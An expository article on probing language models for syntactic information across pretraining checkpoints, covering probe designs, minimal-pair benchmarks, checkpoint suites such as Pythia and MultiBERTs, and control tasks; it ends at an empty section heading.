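# Probing syntactic information across language model pretraining checkpoints

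## What probing across training measures

Researchers probe a neural language model across training to study how it acquires information about grammar. They save copies of the model as it learns from text, and on each copy they train a small classifier to predict a grammatical label, such as noun or verb, from the numbers the model computes for each word. The classifier's scores on successive copies show roughly when the label became recoverable. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing with classifiers to work from 2015 on word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represented words in earlier systems. Most studies since then have used finished models. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in language models and called for more attention to how syntactic knowledge emerges during training.

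### Language models and their checkpoints

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words in context. It learns to do this in pretraining, a long first stage of training on a large body of ordinary text in which nothing marks nouns, subjects or phrases. In the most common form of pretraining, which Millière (2024) describes in *Language Models as Models of Language*, the model receives a stretch of text and estimates how likely each possible next word is. The training program compares the estimate with the word that actually follows, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error it would make in the same context. Each round of adjustment is called a training step.

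A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters at one point in training. Researchers can load the checkpoint from, say, step 10,000, run sentences through the model and record its internal representations. The model first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (GPT-3 splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics"). The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new vector (a list of numbers) for every token. These vectors are the representations. BERT-base, for example, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. The same sentence gives different vectors at different checkpoints because the parameters have changed.

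The oldest models in this literature are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM processes one word at a time and maintains a hidden state, a fixed-size record of the words so far. Nearly all current language models are Transformers, which compare tokens directly. Components called attention heads compute how much each token's new vector should draw on the vectors of other tokens, however far apart they are.

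Masked models are Transformers trained to predict hidden tokens from the text on both sides. They include BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa. ALBERT is a lighter version of BERT that reuses one set of parameters in every layer. RoBERTa keeps BERT's basic design but was trained on 160 gigabytes of text, compared with BERT's 17. Left-to-right models predict each token from the earlier ones only. They include the GPT models and two families whose developers published many training checkpoints, Pythia and OLMo.

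The direction in which a model processes text limits what a probe can find. In a left-to-right model, the vector for the second word of a sentence depends only on the first two words, so it cannot carry information about which verb comes later. In a masked model, the vector can carry that information because it also depends on later words.

### One sentence, three annotations

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, used the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" to explain why subject-verb agreement requires some grasp of structure. The table lists the part of speech of each word in the sentence and its head, the word it depends on.

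| Word | Part of speech | Head | Relation to the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | determiner | keys | determiner |
| keys | noun | are | subject |
| to | preposition | keys | modifier |
| the | determiner | cabinet | determiner |
| cabinet | noun | to | object of the preposition |
| are | verb | none (root) | |
| on | preposition | are | modifier |
| the | determiner | table | determiner |
| table | noun | on | object of the preposition |

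A part-of-speech probe takes the vector for one word and returns a label from the second column. Much of the labelling is easy because words like "the" are always determiners, so identifying the word is enough. "Keys" and "table" can be nouns or verbs, so the probe also needs information about the context.

A dependency probe has to fill in the third column. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained one that chooses each word's head from among the other words and a root marker. The usual measure is the unlabeled attachment score (UAS), the share of words whose head the probe identifies correctly, ignoring the type of relation. A probe that found every head except that of "keys" would have a UAS of 8 out of 9, or 89%, despite missing the one link that determines the verb's form. The score also depends on the annotation scheme. Universal Dependencies, a widely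 used standard, makes "table" the root of this sentence and attaches both "keys" and "are" to it, so a probe that linked "keys" to "are" would be marked wrong for that word.

Constituents are the phrases that nest inside one another to make up a sentence. With its phrases in brackets, the example is "((The keys) (to (the cabinet))) (are (on (the table)))." A constituency probe might take the vectors for the first and last words of a stretch of text and predict what kind of phrase it is, if any. It should label "to the cabinet" a prepositional phrase, "the keys to the cabinet" a noun phrase, and "cabinet are" not a phrase.

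### Probes and their trajectories

In Belinkov's notation, a model *f* turns an input *x* into a representation *f*<sub>l</sub>(*x*) at layer *l*, and a probe *g* maps that representation to a property *z*, such as a part of speech. Researchers train *g* on annotated sentences while holding *f* fixed, then score it on held-out sentences. They repeat this procedure for each checkpoint to study a model across training. Plotting the scores in checkpoint order gives a probe trajectory.

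Probe scores for syntactic labels tend to rise steeply and then plateau well before pretraining ends. The pattern is clearest for parts of speech and less complete for dependencies. The reviews that Graichen and colleagues build on had also concluded that models acquire rich syntactic representations early, and *Probing Across Time* (2021) found that factual and commonsense knowledge appears more slowly. The height and timing of the plateau vary with the model and the task. Scores start above zero because, as Belinkov reports, probes can extract a good deal even from a network with random parameters. A plateau means only that this probe's score has stopped rising, and the representations may still be changing in ways the score does not measure.

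### Decodable, behavioural and used

Interpreting a probe score requires separating three claims about what a model knows or does. Information is *decodable* if a probe of a stated kind can recover it from the model's representations. It shows in the model's *behaviour* if the model's predictions are consistent with it. It is *used* if those predictions depend on it, which researchers test by altering the representations and checking whether the predictions change. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri et al., 2022) makes the same distinctions by dividing the field's methods into diagnostic, behavioural and causal probing.

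In "The keys to the cabinet are", number is decodable if a probe can predict from the model's vectors that the subject is plural. The model passes the behavioural test if, given "The keys to the cabinet", it assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is". To test whether the model uses the number information, a researcher would change it from plural to singular inside the model and check whether "is" becomes more probable than "are".

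A model can choose the correct verb form in most English sentences while ignoring syntax. Linzen and colleagues trained an LSTM specifically to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural, and it erred in only 0.83% of cases, but a version that saw only the common nouns erred in just 4.2%. The hard cases contain attractors, which are nouns that stand between subject and verb and have the opposite number to the subject, such as "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet are". With four attractors, the specially trained LSTM had an error rate of 17.6%, while an LSTM trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the harder cases. This weakness belongs to the older LSTM architecture. Millière cites later work in which BERT performed almost perfectly on the same task, even with several attractors.

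A probe can also decode information at one point in a sentence even when the model goes on to choose the wrong verb. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, probed a two-layer LSTM for number as it read sentences word by word. In the upper layer's memory cell, which holds information over time, average probe accuracy was 91% for sentences where the LSTM preferred the correct verb and 65% where it preferred the wrong one, compared with 50% for guessing. Even in the failures, the probes did best at or just after the subject and the verb. In a further test on sentences with one attractor, accuracy for the failures dropped below chance after the attractor, so the probe tended to predict the opposite number. Saying only that the LSTM "encodes number" would leave out that the information was present at the subject but had been lost or reversed by the time the verb was due.

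Conversely, a probe may find information that the model's prediction does not depend on. Lasri and colleagues found that a noun's number was almost perfectly decodable from the noun's own vector in every layer of BERT. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) intervened on the same model. Reversing the number information at the subject's position in the top three layers left BERT's choice between "is" and "are" unchanged, while reversing it at the verb's position in the last layer cut accuracy to 7.6%. The architecture guarantees part of the last-layer result, because BERT predicts a hidden word from the final vector at that word's own position. By that layer, the number still decodable at the subject's position can no longer affect the verb.

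Lasri and colleagues state that a model can use only information that is extractable from its representations, but may leave some of that information unused. If a sufficiently powerful probe first detects number information at a certain checkpoint, the model cannot have begun using that information earlier, though it may have begun much later or not at all. The probe must be sufficiently powerful because a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a non-linear form.

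### Minimal pairs and BLiMP

The standard way to track a model's behaviour over training is to test it on minimal pairs, which can be done at any checkpoint. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one small respect, one grammatical and one not, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is" instead of "are". The model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The test doesn't require training a classifier, so the result cannot reflect what a classifier has learned instead of what the model has.

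The best-known collection is *BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019). It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs in 12 categories of English grammar. The categories include subject-verb agreement ("These casseroles disgust Kayla" against "disgusts Kayla"), reflexive pronouns ("Many girls insulted themselves" against "herself") and islands, which are structures that a question word cannot move out of ("Which bikes is John fixing?" against "Which is John fixing bikes?"). A program generated the sentences from templates that linguists had written. Twenty people judged each pair in a sample, and their majority vote matched the intended answer 96.4% of the time, while single judges matched it 88.6% of the time. Against a chance level of 50%, GPT-2 scored 81.5%, an LSTM 69.8% and a simple model based on five-word sequences 61.2%.

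For a left-to-right model the probability of a sentence follows from the chain rule. With *w*<sub>t</sub> for the token at position *t*,

$$\log P(W) = \sum_{t} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1}).$$

In the pair about the keys, the five words before the verb contribute the same amount to both sentences, so the comparison depends only on the verb and the words after it.

A masked model has no such formula, because it predicts each word from both sides. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, evaluated a substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood. The procedure hides the first token, records the log probability that the model gives to the true token in that place, restores it, and moves on to the next. The score is the sum:

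$$\mathrm{PLL}(W) = \sum_{t} \log P(w_t \mid \text{all the other tokens}).$$

A nine-token sentence takes nine passes through the model. With this procedure, the words before the verb no longer cancel out, because the model's input still includes "are" or "is" when "keys" is hidden, and a plural noun should be more probable with "are". The two formulas therefore measure related but different things, and a gap of a few points between a masked and a left-to-right model does not necessarily reflect a difference in grammar.

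Even among masked models, the scoring rule affects the results. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, showed that the original procedure inflates the score of any word that the model splits into several tokens. BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", and any one of these is easy to guess when the other two are visible. They instead mask the target token together with all later tokens in the same word. This raised RoBERTa-base from 85.4% to 86.7% on BLiMP and BERT-base from 84.2% to 84.7%. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) used either one mask or six for each target and kept whichever scored better on each task, so its results are hard to compare with those from a fixed rule. A curve over checkpoints should use one rule throughout, because a change in scoring could be mistaken for learning.

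*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's templates because they often yield sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had already argued that the implausibility should not favour either sentence in a pair, since both are equally odd. Their argument does not address the lack of variety, and a model could do well on a template without handling the same construction elsewhere. BLiMP's overall average can also rise even though the model has learned nothing about one of the categories. The LSTM that scored 69.8% overall reached 91.7% on reflexive pronouns but 46.6% on islands, slightly below chance.

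## Choosing training runs and checkpoints

Researchers can probe a model only at the checkpoints that were saved. If a probe scores no better at one checkpoint than on an untrained network, but is near its final score at the next, the rise happened somewhere between the two, and a better probe cannot locate it more precisely. Probing also misses a brief fall and recovery between two checkpoints. Pretraining is expensive, so most probing studies rely on checkpoints saved on schedules that a few developers chose, sometimes for other purposes.

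### The public suites

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) describes 25 training runs of BERT-base with different seeds, made to separate the effects of BERT's training procedure from the accidents of a single run. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its initial parameters and the order of its data. Intermediate checkpoints were published for only five of these runs. They include the untrained model at step 0, which Google's *MultiBERTs, Intermediate Checkpoint* documents for one of the seeds.

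Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) designed the *Pythia* suite for studying language model training. They trained left-to-right models in each of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, once on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and once on a copy without near-duplicates. Their tools can rebuild the batch of text used at any training step, so a researcher can count how often a construction occurred before a given checkpoint.

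*OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), covers only the start of pretraining. After finishing its official one-billion-parameter model, Ai2 trained again from that model's initial parameters to produce it.

| Suite | Runs with intermediate checkpoints | First trained checkpoint | Spacing | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | 5 | step 20,000 | every 20,000 steps to 200,000, then every 100,000 to 2 million | at most 131,072 |
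| Pythia | 16 (8 sizes, 2 versions of the text) | step 1 | powers of two to 512, then every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000 | 2,097,152 |
| OLMo 2 1B early training | 1 | step 1,000 | every 1,000 steps to 36,000 | about 2.1 million |

Each Pythia run has 154 checkpoints, including step 0. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine seeds at each of five small model sizes, with checkpoints on the same schedule.

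The early OLMo checkpoints come from a different run than the official OLMo 2 checkpoints. Large training runs are not exactly repeatable, and Ai2 warns that performance may differ slightly between the two runs. Both have checkpoints at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, so a researcher can compare them at those steps before joining the early curve to the rest of the official run.

### Why step 20,000 is too late for BERT

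Müller-Eberstein et al. (2023) set out to probe MultiBERTs for nine kinds of linguistic information in *Subspace Chronicles*. In their first experiments, many probes were already close to their final scores at step 20,000. The official release has no checkpoints between steps 0 and 20,000, so most of the rise in these scores falls between two consecutive checkpoints.

They therefore retrained the models from the five original sets of initial parameters and saved 29 earlier checkpoints for each: one at step 10, then every 100 steps to 1,000 and every 1,000 steps to 19,000. The steepest improvement came between steps 1,000 and 10,000, where there are ten new checkpoints but no official ones. Part-of-speech probes passed 90% of their final score within the first 10,000 steps. Dependency probes kept improving slowly until about step 100,000, so the official checkpoints cover the last part of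 their improvement.

The exact text used to train MultiBERTs is not public, and the new runs used a similar but not identical corpus. To check whether the new runs could be joined to the official ones, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues continued training to step 40,000 and compared the overlapping checkpoints. The probe scores followed the same path, but the representations matched less well. The directions that the probes relied on differed by about 60 degrees between a new run and its official counterpart, where 0 means identical and 90 means unrelated. Runs with different seeds differed by more than 80 degrees. The joined curve is therefore reasonable for scores, but a measure of how far representations move between neighbouring checkpoints cannot be used across the join at step 20,000.

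A study can also start late because the researcher chose a late first checkpoint. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) used eight checkpoints from each of six Pythia sizes, beginning at step 1,000. Its probes, which predicted a target variable in four kinds of task, already scored at least 0.99 out of 1 at step 1,000 for every model size. Any onset must therefore lie among Pythia's 11 earlier checkpoints, counting step 0.

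### Converting steps to tokens

A training step is not a fixed amount of text. In Pythia, each step uses a batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens:

$$1{,}024 \times 2{,}048 = 2{,}097{,}152 \text{ tokens per step},$$

so 1,000 steps amount to 2,097,152,000 tokens, or about 2.1 billion. Van der Wal and colleagues give the sequence length as 2,049 because 2,048 next-token predictions need one extra token at the end. The OLMo checkpoint at step 10,000 has a label of 21 billion tokens, which gives practically the same amount per step.

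BERT is harder to convert. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues equate 10,000 steps with 133 million subword tokens. The batch size and maximum length seem to give ten times as many:

$$256 \times 512 \times 10{,}000 = 1{,}310{,}720{,}000.$$

The two figures count different things. The larger one counts positions, as if every sequence filled all 512. When a sequence is shorter, padding takes up the remaining positions, and padding contains no text. The corpus for the new runs had 5.7 billion tokens in 109 million sentence pairs, or about 52 tokens per pair, and

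$$\frac{5.7 \text{ billion}}{109 \text{ million}} \times 256 \times 10{,}000 \approx 134 \text{ million},$$

which matches the published figure apart from rounding. The 133 million are therefore tokens of actual text.

That figure is for the new runs and may be far too low for the official MultiBERTs. Sellam and colleagues used the full length of 512 tokens from the start to expose the model to more tokens, and they allowed up to 80 masked tokens per sequence. Neither setting would have made much difference if a typical sequence had 52 tokens, about seven of them masked. So the official sequences were probably much longer, which would put the true count for an official checkpoint somewhere between the two figures.

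Comparisons with other models depend on which token count is used. BERT's step 10,000 corresponds in tokens to Pythia's step 64 under the smaller count and step 625 under the larger one. Even with an exact count, the two models don't learn the same amount from each token. Pythia learns from predicting every token, while BERT learns mainly from the masked ones, which made up 14% of the corpus for the new runs. Token counts also include repeated text, and the Pythia models trained on data without near-duplicates went through that data about one and a half times.

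### Logarithmic and linear spacing

Checkpoints can be spaced logarithmically, with each step number a constant multiple of the previous one, or linearly, with equal gaps. Pythia uses both. Its early checkpoints fall at powers of two up to step 512, so researchers can date a change in that range to within a factor of two. From step 1,000 the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so relative precision improves as training goes on. Researchers can still date a change between steps 1,000 and 2,000 only to within a factor of two, but they can date one between steps 100,000 and 101,000 to within 1%.

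For syntax, most of the Pythia checkpoints fall in periods when little changes. Van der Wal and colleagues found that probe scores in the smaller Pythia models began to improve around step 1,000 and rose rapidly until about step 10,000. Only ten of the 154 checkpoints fall in that range, and researchers who use a subset to save computation can lose most of them. Van der Wal and colleagues ran their own benchmark tests on every checkpoint up to step 1,000, then on steps 3,000, 13,000, 23,000 and so on. The gap between steps 3,000 and 13,000 covers most of the period when the probe scores were rising.

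The OLMo checkpoints have the same spacing as the linear part of Pythia's, but there are none between steps 0 and 1,000. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probed all 37 of them. A probe for morally loaded words ("betrayed" against "greeted") met the criterion for onset at step 1,000, the first trained checkpoint, so the change could have come at any point before that. Its accuracy averaged about 95% by step 4,000 and stayed nearly flat over the 32 later checkpoints. A probe for errors in word order and agreement met the criterion only at step 6,000, so there are several trained checkpoints before its onset.

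Coarse checkpoint spacing is the biggest problem when a score falls and then recovers. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names, where the correct continuation is the other name. For a short period early in training, Pythia models did worse than chance because they had begun to copy the repeated name but could not yet suppress it adequately. Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart were too far apart to resolve the dip. Dahiya and Blondin retrained the 160-million-parameter model for 10,000 steps and published the results as *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*. They saved a checkpoint every 50 steps through the transition and found the low point at step 2,850.

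That date comes from the new run. Its loss on held-out text (a measure of prediction error) stayed within 0.056 of the public model's from step 2,000 onward, but at step 1,000 the two differed by 0.287, so the public model may have reached its low point somewhat earlier or later. Repeating a run with more frequent checkpoints can show the shape of a change in detail, but not exactly when the change happened in the original, sparsely saved run.

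The scale of the horizontal axis affects how a published curve looks. On a linear axis, the first 10,000 steps of MultiBERTs take up 0.5% of the width, so a rise that lasted thousands of steps looks like a vertical line. On a logarithmic axis starting at step 1, Pythia's last 133,000 steps, which are 93% of training, take up only 22% of the width, so a long plateau looks short.

### Learning-rate warm-up

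The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Most training schedules begin with a warm-up, in which the rate climbs from near zero to a peak, and then lower it gradually. In MultiBERTs the warm-up lasts 10,000 steps. If the rate rises in a straight line to a peak of *η*, the rates up to step *t* of the warm-up add up to approximately

$$\frac{\eta\, t^2}{2 \times 10{,}000}.$$

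The learning rates add up to 50*η* by step 1,000, the same as for 50 steps at the full rate, and to 5,000*η* by step 10,000. This sum is only a rough guide to how far the model has moved, since successive steps can move the weights in different directions. Still, from the schedule alone one would expect slow progress before step 1,000 and much faster progress afterwards. The steep phase that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues report also ends at about the same step as the warm-up.

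They acknowledge that the schedule can affect how much representations change, but found that the changes did not strictly follow it. The directions used by their probes shifted particularly far around the first 100 steps, when the learning rate was still very low. This is evidence only about how representations move, so the timing of the rise in scores could still depend on the warm-up. Settling this would require runs that differ only in warm-up length, which none of the three suites includes.

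Pythia's peak learning rate falls from 0.001 for the 70-million-parameter model to 0.00012 for the largest, so a difference in when syntactic information emerges in the two models may come from the learning rate as well as the size. An early checkpoint is also not equivalent to a model from a short training run. At step 20,000 of a two-million-step schedule, the learning rate is still close to its peak, whereas in a run planned for 20,000 steps it would have decayed by then.

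### Checking the files

Even a well-chosen grid is useless if the files are mislabeled. Xun computed a hash of every model file, a short code that changes if the contents do, and required all the checkpoints of a run to have different hashes. The public files for Pythia-2.8B failed this check. Xun also cites a March 2026 report, on the GitHub page of Pythia's developer EleutherAI, that the checkpoints from step 0 to step 6,300 were the same. The upper limit is odd, since Pythia has no checkpoint at step 6,300.

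*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* (Li, 2026) confirms that there were identical copies and shows that the fault extended well beyond the early steps. Li examined five generations of the 2.8B files. In the newest repository for the model trained on the standard Pile, two file formats held the same parameters at every step, nearly identical to those of the deduplicated model's final checkpoint. A third format, which splits each checkpoint across several files, held the deduplicated model's parameters for the matching step. Li found no noticeable faults in the two oldest generations and reported that EleutherAI was fixing the corrupt files.

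A study that loaded either of the first two formats would have found probe performance flat at the level of a finished model from step 0 onward, which could be mistaken for an extremely early plateau. A simple test is to check that the step-0 checkpoint predicts text no better than an untrained network. The error in the split files is harder to catch because they would produce an ordinary-looking curve for the wrong model. Their hashes differ from step to step, so only comparing the files with the deduplicated repository would expose the error.

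Checkpoint files can also be intact but mislabeled. Li resumed training the deduplicated 2.8B model from step 0 on each version of the Pile, and the standard version consistently gave results closer to the published checkpoints. In the same test, the deduplicated 70M model came closer with the deduplicated version, as expected. Li considers this convincing but not conclusive evidence that EleutherAI trained the deduplicated 2.8B model on the wrong data. If so, comparing the two 2.8B models cannot show the effect of removing duplicates.

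According to an unsigned online note, *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, some of the first Pythia runs used batches twice as large, and their developers doubled the step labels to keep the token counts comparable. In those older files for the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models, the checkpoint labelled "step1000" comes from step 500.

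## Building the probe and its controls

Researchers keep the probe's design and training data the same at every checkpoint because both affect its score. They also need baselines, because a classifier can label many words correctly from vectors that contain no learned grammar.

### The procedure at one checkpoint

The researcher freezes the checkpoint, runs an annotated corpus through it, and stores the resulting vectors. If the model splits a word into several tokens, the researcher must reduce their vectors to one. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) averaged the token vectors, while *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) took the last one. In a left-to-right model, only the last token's vector depends on the whole word.

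The probe can take its input from one layer or from a learned weighted sum of layers. *Derivational Probing* (2025) uses the sum

$$m_i = \gamma \sum_{k} w_k\, h_i^{k},$$

where *h*<sub>i</sub><sup>k</sup> is the vector of word *i* at layer *k*, the weights *w*<sub>k</sub> are positive and add up to 1, and *γ* sets the overall scale. The weights and the scale are trained together with the probe.

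The choice of layer affects the measured trajectory. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, probed Pythia models for which item a prompt had paired with which name. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the accuracy gap between the best and final layers widened throughout pretraining, reaching 31.7 percentage points. A curve for the final layer alone would have understated the improvement in earlier layers. Probing a weighted sum of the layers avoids having to choose one, but the score can stay flat while information moves between layers.

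The researcher fits the probe on one part of the corpus, uses a second part to choose settings such as the layer, and reports accuracy on a third. Ravulapalli and Chadha left out an older analysis that chose the best layer by test accuracy, which biases the score upwards.

At the next checkpoint the researcher repeats all this with the same sentences, the same split and the same probe design. Identical settings can still have different effects. Li and Subramani's linear probe has the closed-form solution

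$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y,$$

where *X* holds the training vectors, *Y* the labels, and *λ* = 0.01 penalises large weights. If the vectors at a later checkpoint are ten times as long, the same *λ* has a hundredth of its former effect. Rescaling each dimension to a standard spread before training removes this difference.

### Probes for tags, arcs and phrases

The simplest part-of-speech probe is linear. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained one on the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of annotated English with 45 tags:

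$$P(\text{tag} \mid h_i) = \mathrm{softmax}(A h_i + b).$$

The matrix *A* has one row for each of the 45 tags, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Hewitt and Liang compared this probe with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks that can combine features in non-linear ways. Their MLP with one hidden layer computes softmax(*W*<sub>2</sub> *g*(*W*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>i</sub>)), where *g* replaces negative numbers with zero.

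A probe for dependency arcs has to compare each word with every possible head. Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe does so with a single matrix:

$$P(\text{head of } i \text{ is } j) = \mathrm{softmax}_j(h_j^\top A h_i + b).$$

To find the head of "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the probe scores every word in the sentence, and "are" should score highest. It chooses each word's head separately, so the arcs need not form a tree. For the separate task of naming the relation, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, gave the probe the vectors of a word and its correct head, joined end to end.

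In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) also joined two vectors. Their probe predicts the label of the smallest phrase that contains both words, so "keys" and "cabinet" should give a noun phrase. It reached 84.4% accuracy on RoBERTa. To recover whole trees, they trained three linear classifiers on neighbouring words. The first predicts the label of the smallest shared phrase, the second predicts how much deeper or shallower that phrase is than the one before, and the third predicts the label of any one-word phrase. The assembled trees had an F1 score of 82.6 for RoBERTa, where both missed and spurious phrases lower the score. The same method scored 51.4 on a BERT with random Transformer weights.

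### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning designed the structural probe to test a stricter hypothesis, that distances between vectors match distances in the dependency tree. The tree distance between two words is the number of arcs on the path between them. In the example, "keys" is one arc from "are", while "cabinet" is three arcs away although it stands right next to the verb. The probe is a matrix *B* that transforms the vectors, and the predicted distance is

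$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = (B(h_i - h_j))^\top (B(h_i - h_j)).$$

With *d*<sub>T</sub> for the tree distance and |*s*| for the length of sentence *s*, training minimises

$$\sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_T(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \right|.$$

Hewitt and Manning report that squared distance worked better than plain distance. This may be because squared distance can fit a tree exactly. If every arc is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, the squared distance between two words equals the number of arcs between them, by Pythagoras. Plain distance cannot fit even a head with three dependents. Each pair of dependents would have to be 2 apart with the head exactly halfway between them, which is possible for two dependents but not for three. *Derivational Probing* nevertheless uses plain distance, so its probe can only approximate most trees.

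The researcher links all the words into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance. UUAS, the undirected version of UAS, ignores which of two linked words is the head. A companion probe supplies the direction by matching the squared length of *Bh*<sub>i</sub> to the word's depth, which is its number of arcs from the root. The deeper of two linked words is the dependent.

BERT-base scored 79.8% at its seventh layer, compared with 48.9% for a baseline that links each word to the next. Giving *B* more than 64 or 128 rows did not improve the results, although BERT-base's vectors have 768 dimensions. A linear transformation to a fairly small space is therefore enough to recover most links.

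### Why an untrained model can score well

At step 0 a model's word vectors are random, but each word starts from the same vector in every sentence, and later layers preserve much of the word's identity. A probe trained on annotated examples can therefore learn that vectors like the one for "table" usually belong to a noun. Most English words have one usual tag, so a probe that memorises these pairings labels most words correctly even though the model has learned nothing. Testing on held-out sentences doesn't prevent this because most of their words also appear in the probe's training sentences.

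A more direct safeguard is to exclude the test words from the probe's training data. Reblitz-Richardson lists this among the standard controls but withheld whole constructions instead, arguing that doing so was the stronger test for the research question. Withholding constructions may not prevent the probe from memorising words, since a new construction can contain words from the training data.

Baselines show how much of a score such shortcuts could explain. If each word has one random vector, the probe can only memorise. Static word vectors, such as those of fastText, add general information learned about each word, but nothing about the sentence it appears in. The step-0 checkpoint has random word vectors too, but its untrained layers mix in information about neighbouring words and their positions.

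Static vectors are a strong baseline for parts of speech. Pimentel and colleagues measured the uncertainty about a word's tag in bits. For English, it was 3.61 bits without a vector, 0.39 with the fastText vector and 0.23 with the vector from a multilingual BERT. Context therefore removed only 0.16 bits more, and in six of eleven languages the BERT vectors did no better than fastText. For English dependency relations, the uncertainty fell from 4.48 bits to 1.00 with fastText and 0.45 with BERT. A rise in a part-of-speech curve may thus mostly reflect learning about individual words, and a dependency curve is better evidence about syntax.

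Studies of finished models often use a baseline that is only partly untrained. Arps and colleagues randomised BERT's Transformer layers but kept its trained input vectors. Hewitt and Manning placed a random LSTM layer on top of the trained word vectors of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, which raised UUAS from 26.8% for the word vectors alone to 59.8%. In a real step-0 checkpoint, the word vectors are untrained too. Improvement over that checkpoint therefore includes what the model learned about words as well as context, and is not comparable with improvement over these baselines.

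### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. For parts of speech, a program draws a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, in proportion to how common the tags are, and applies it to every occurrence of the word, so "the" might be labelled a past-tense verb in every sentence. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to identify the word and recall its tag. For dependencies, the program assigns each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

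Selectivity is the accuracy on the linguistic task minus the accuracy on the control task. The table gives Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech results for ELMo and for a random LSTM layer on ELMo's word vectors. Subtracting selectivity from part-of-speech accuracy gives the control accuracies.

| Vectors | Probe | Tag accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
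| Random LSTM layer | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| Random LSTM layer | MLP | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | MLP | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

On ELMo's first layer, the MLP is more accurate than the linear probe by 0.1 points:

$$97.3 - 97.2 = 0.1.$$

Its selectivity is lower by 21.5 points:

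$$(97.3 - 92.8) - (97.2 - 71.2) = 4.5 - 26.0 = -21.5.$$

The MLP can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so it could have memorised the real tags, and its high score is weak evidence of what ELMo provides. The linear probe reached nearly the same accuracy with much less capacity to memorise.

Reducing the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, a common method that switches off random units during training, slightly lowered the 1,000-unit MLP's selectivity, to 4.1. On dependencies, the 1,000-unit MLP scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. The bilinear probe was less accurate, at 89.0%, but had a higher selectivity of 6.6.

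The table also shows that control accuracy depends on the vectors as well as the probe. The linear probe's tag accuracy is only 0.3 points higher on ELMo's second layer than on the random LSTM layer, but its selectivity is 10.8 points higher, almost entirely because its control accuracy is lower. Hewitt and Liang infer that words are harder to identify from the second layer's vectors, so that a probe must find the tags by other means. If so, probes on two checkpoints can have equal tag accuracy for different reasons.

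*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy measures the probe at all. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real tags. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any probe compared, although other tests in the paper favoured the prompt-based probe. Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks remove ambiguity, since "love" receives the same tag in every context, and that memorising words is part of knowing a language. Control tasks remain in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probes.

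### When accuracy and selectivity diverge during training

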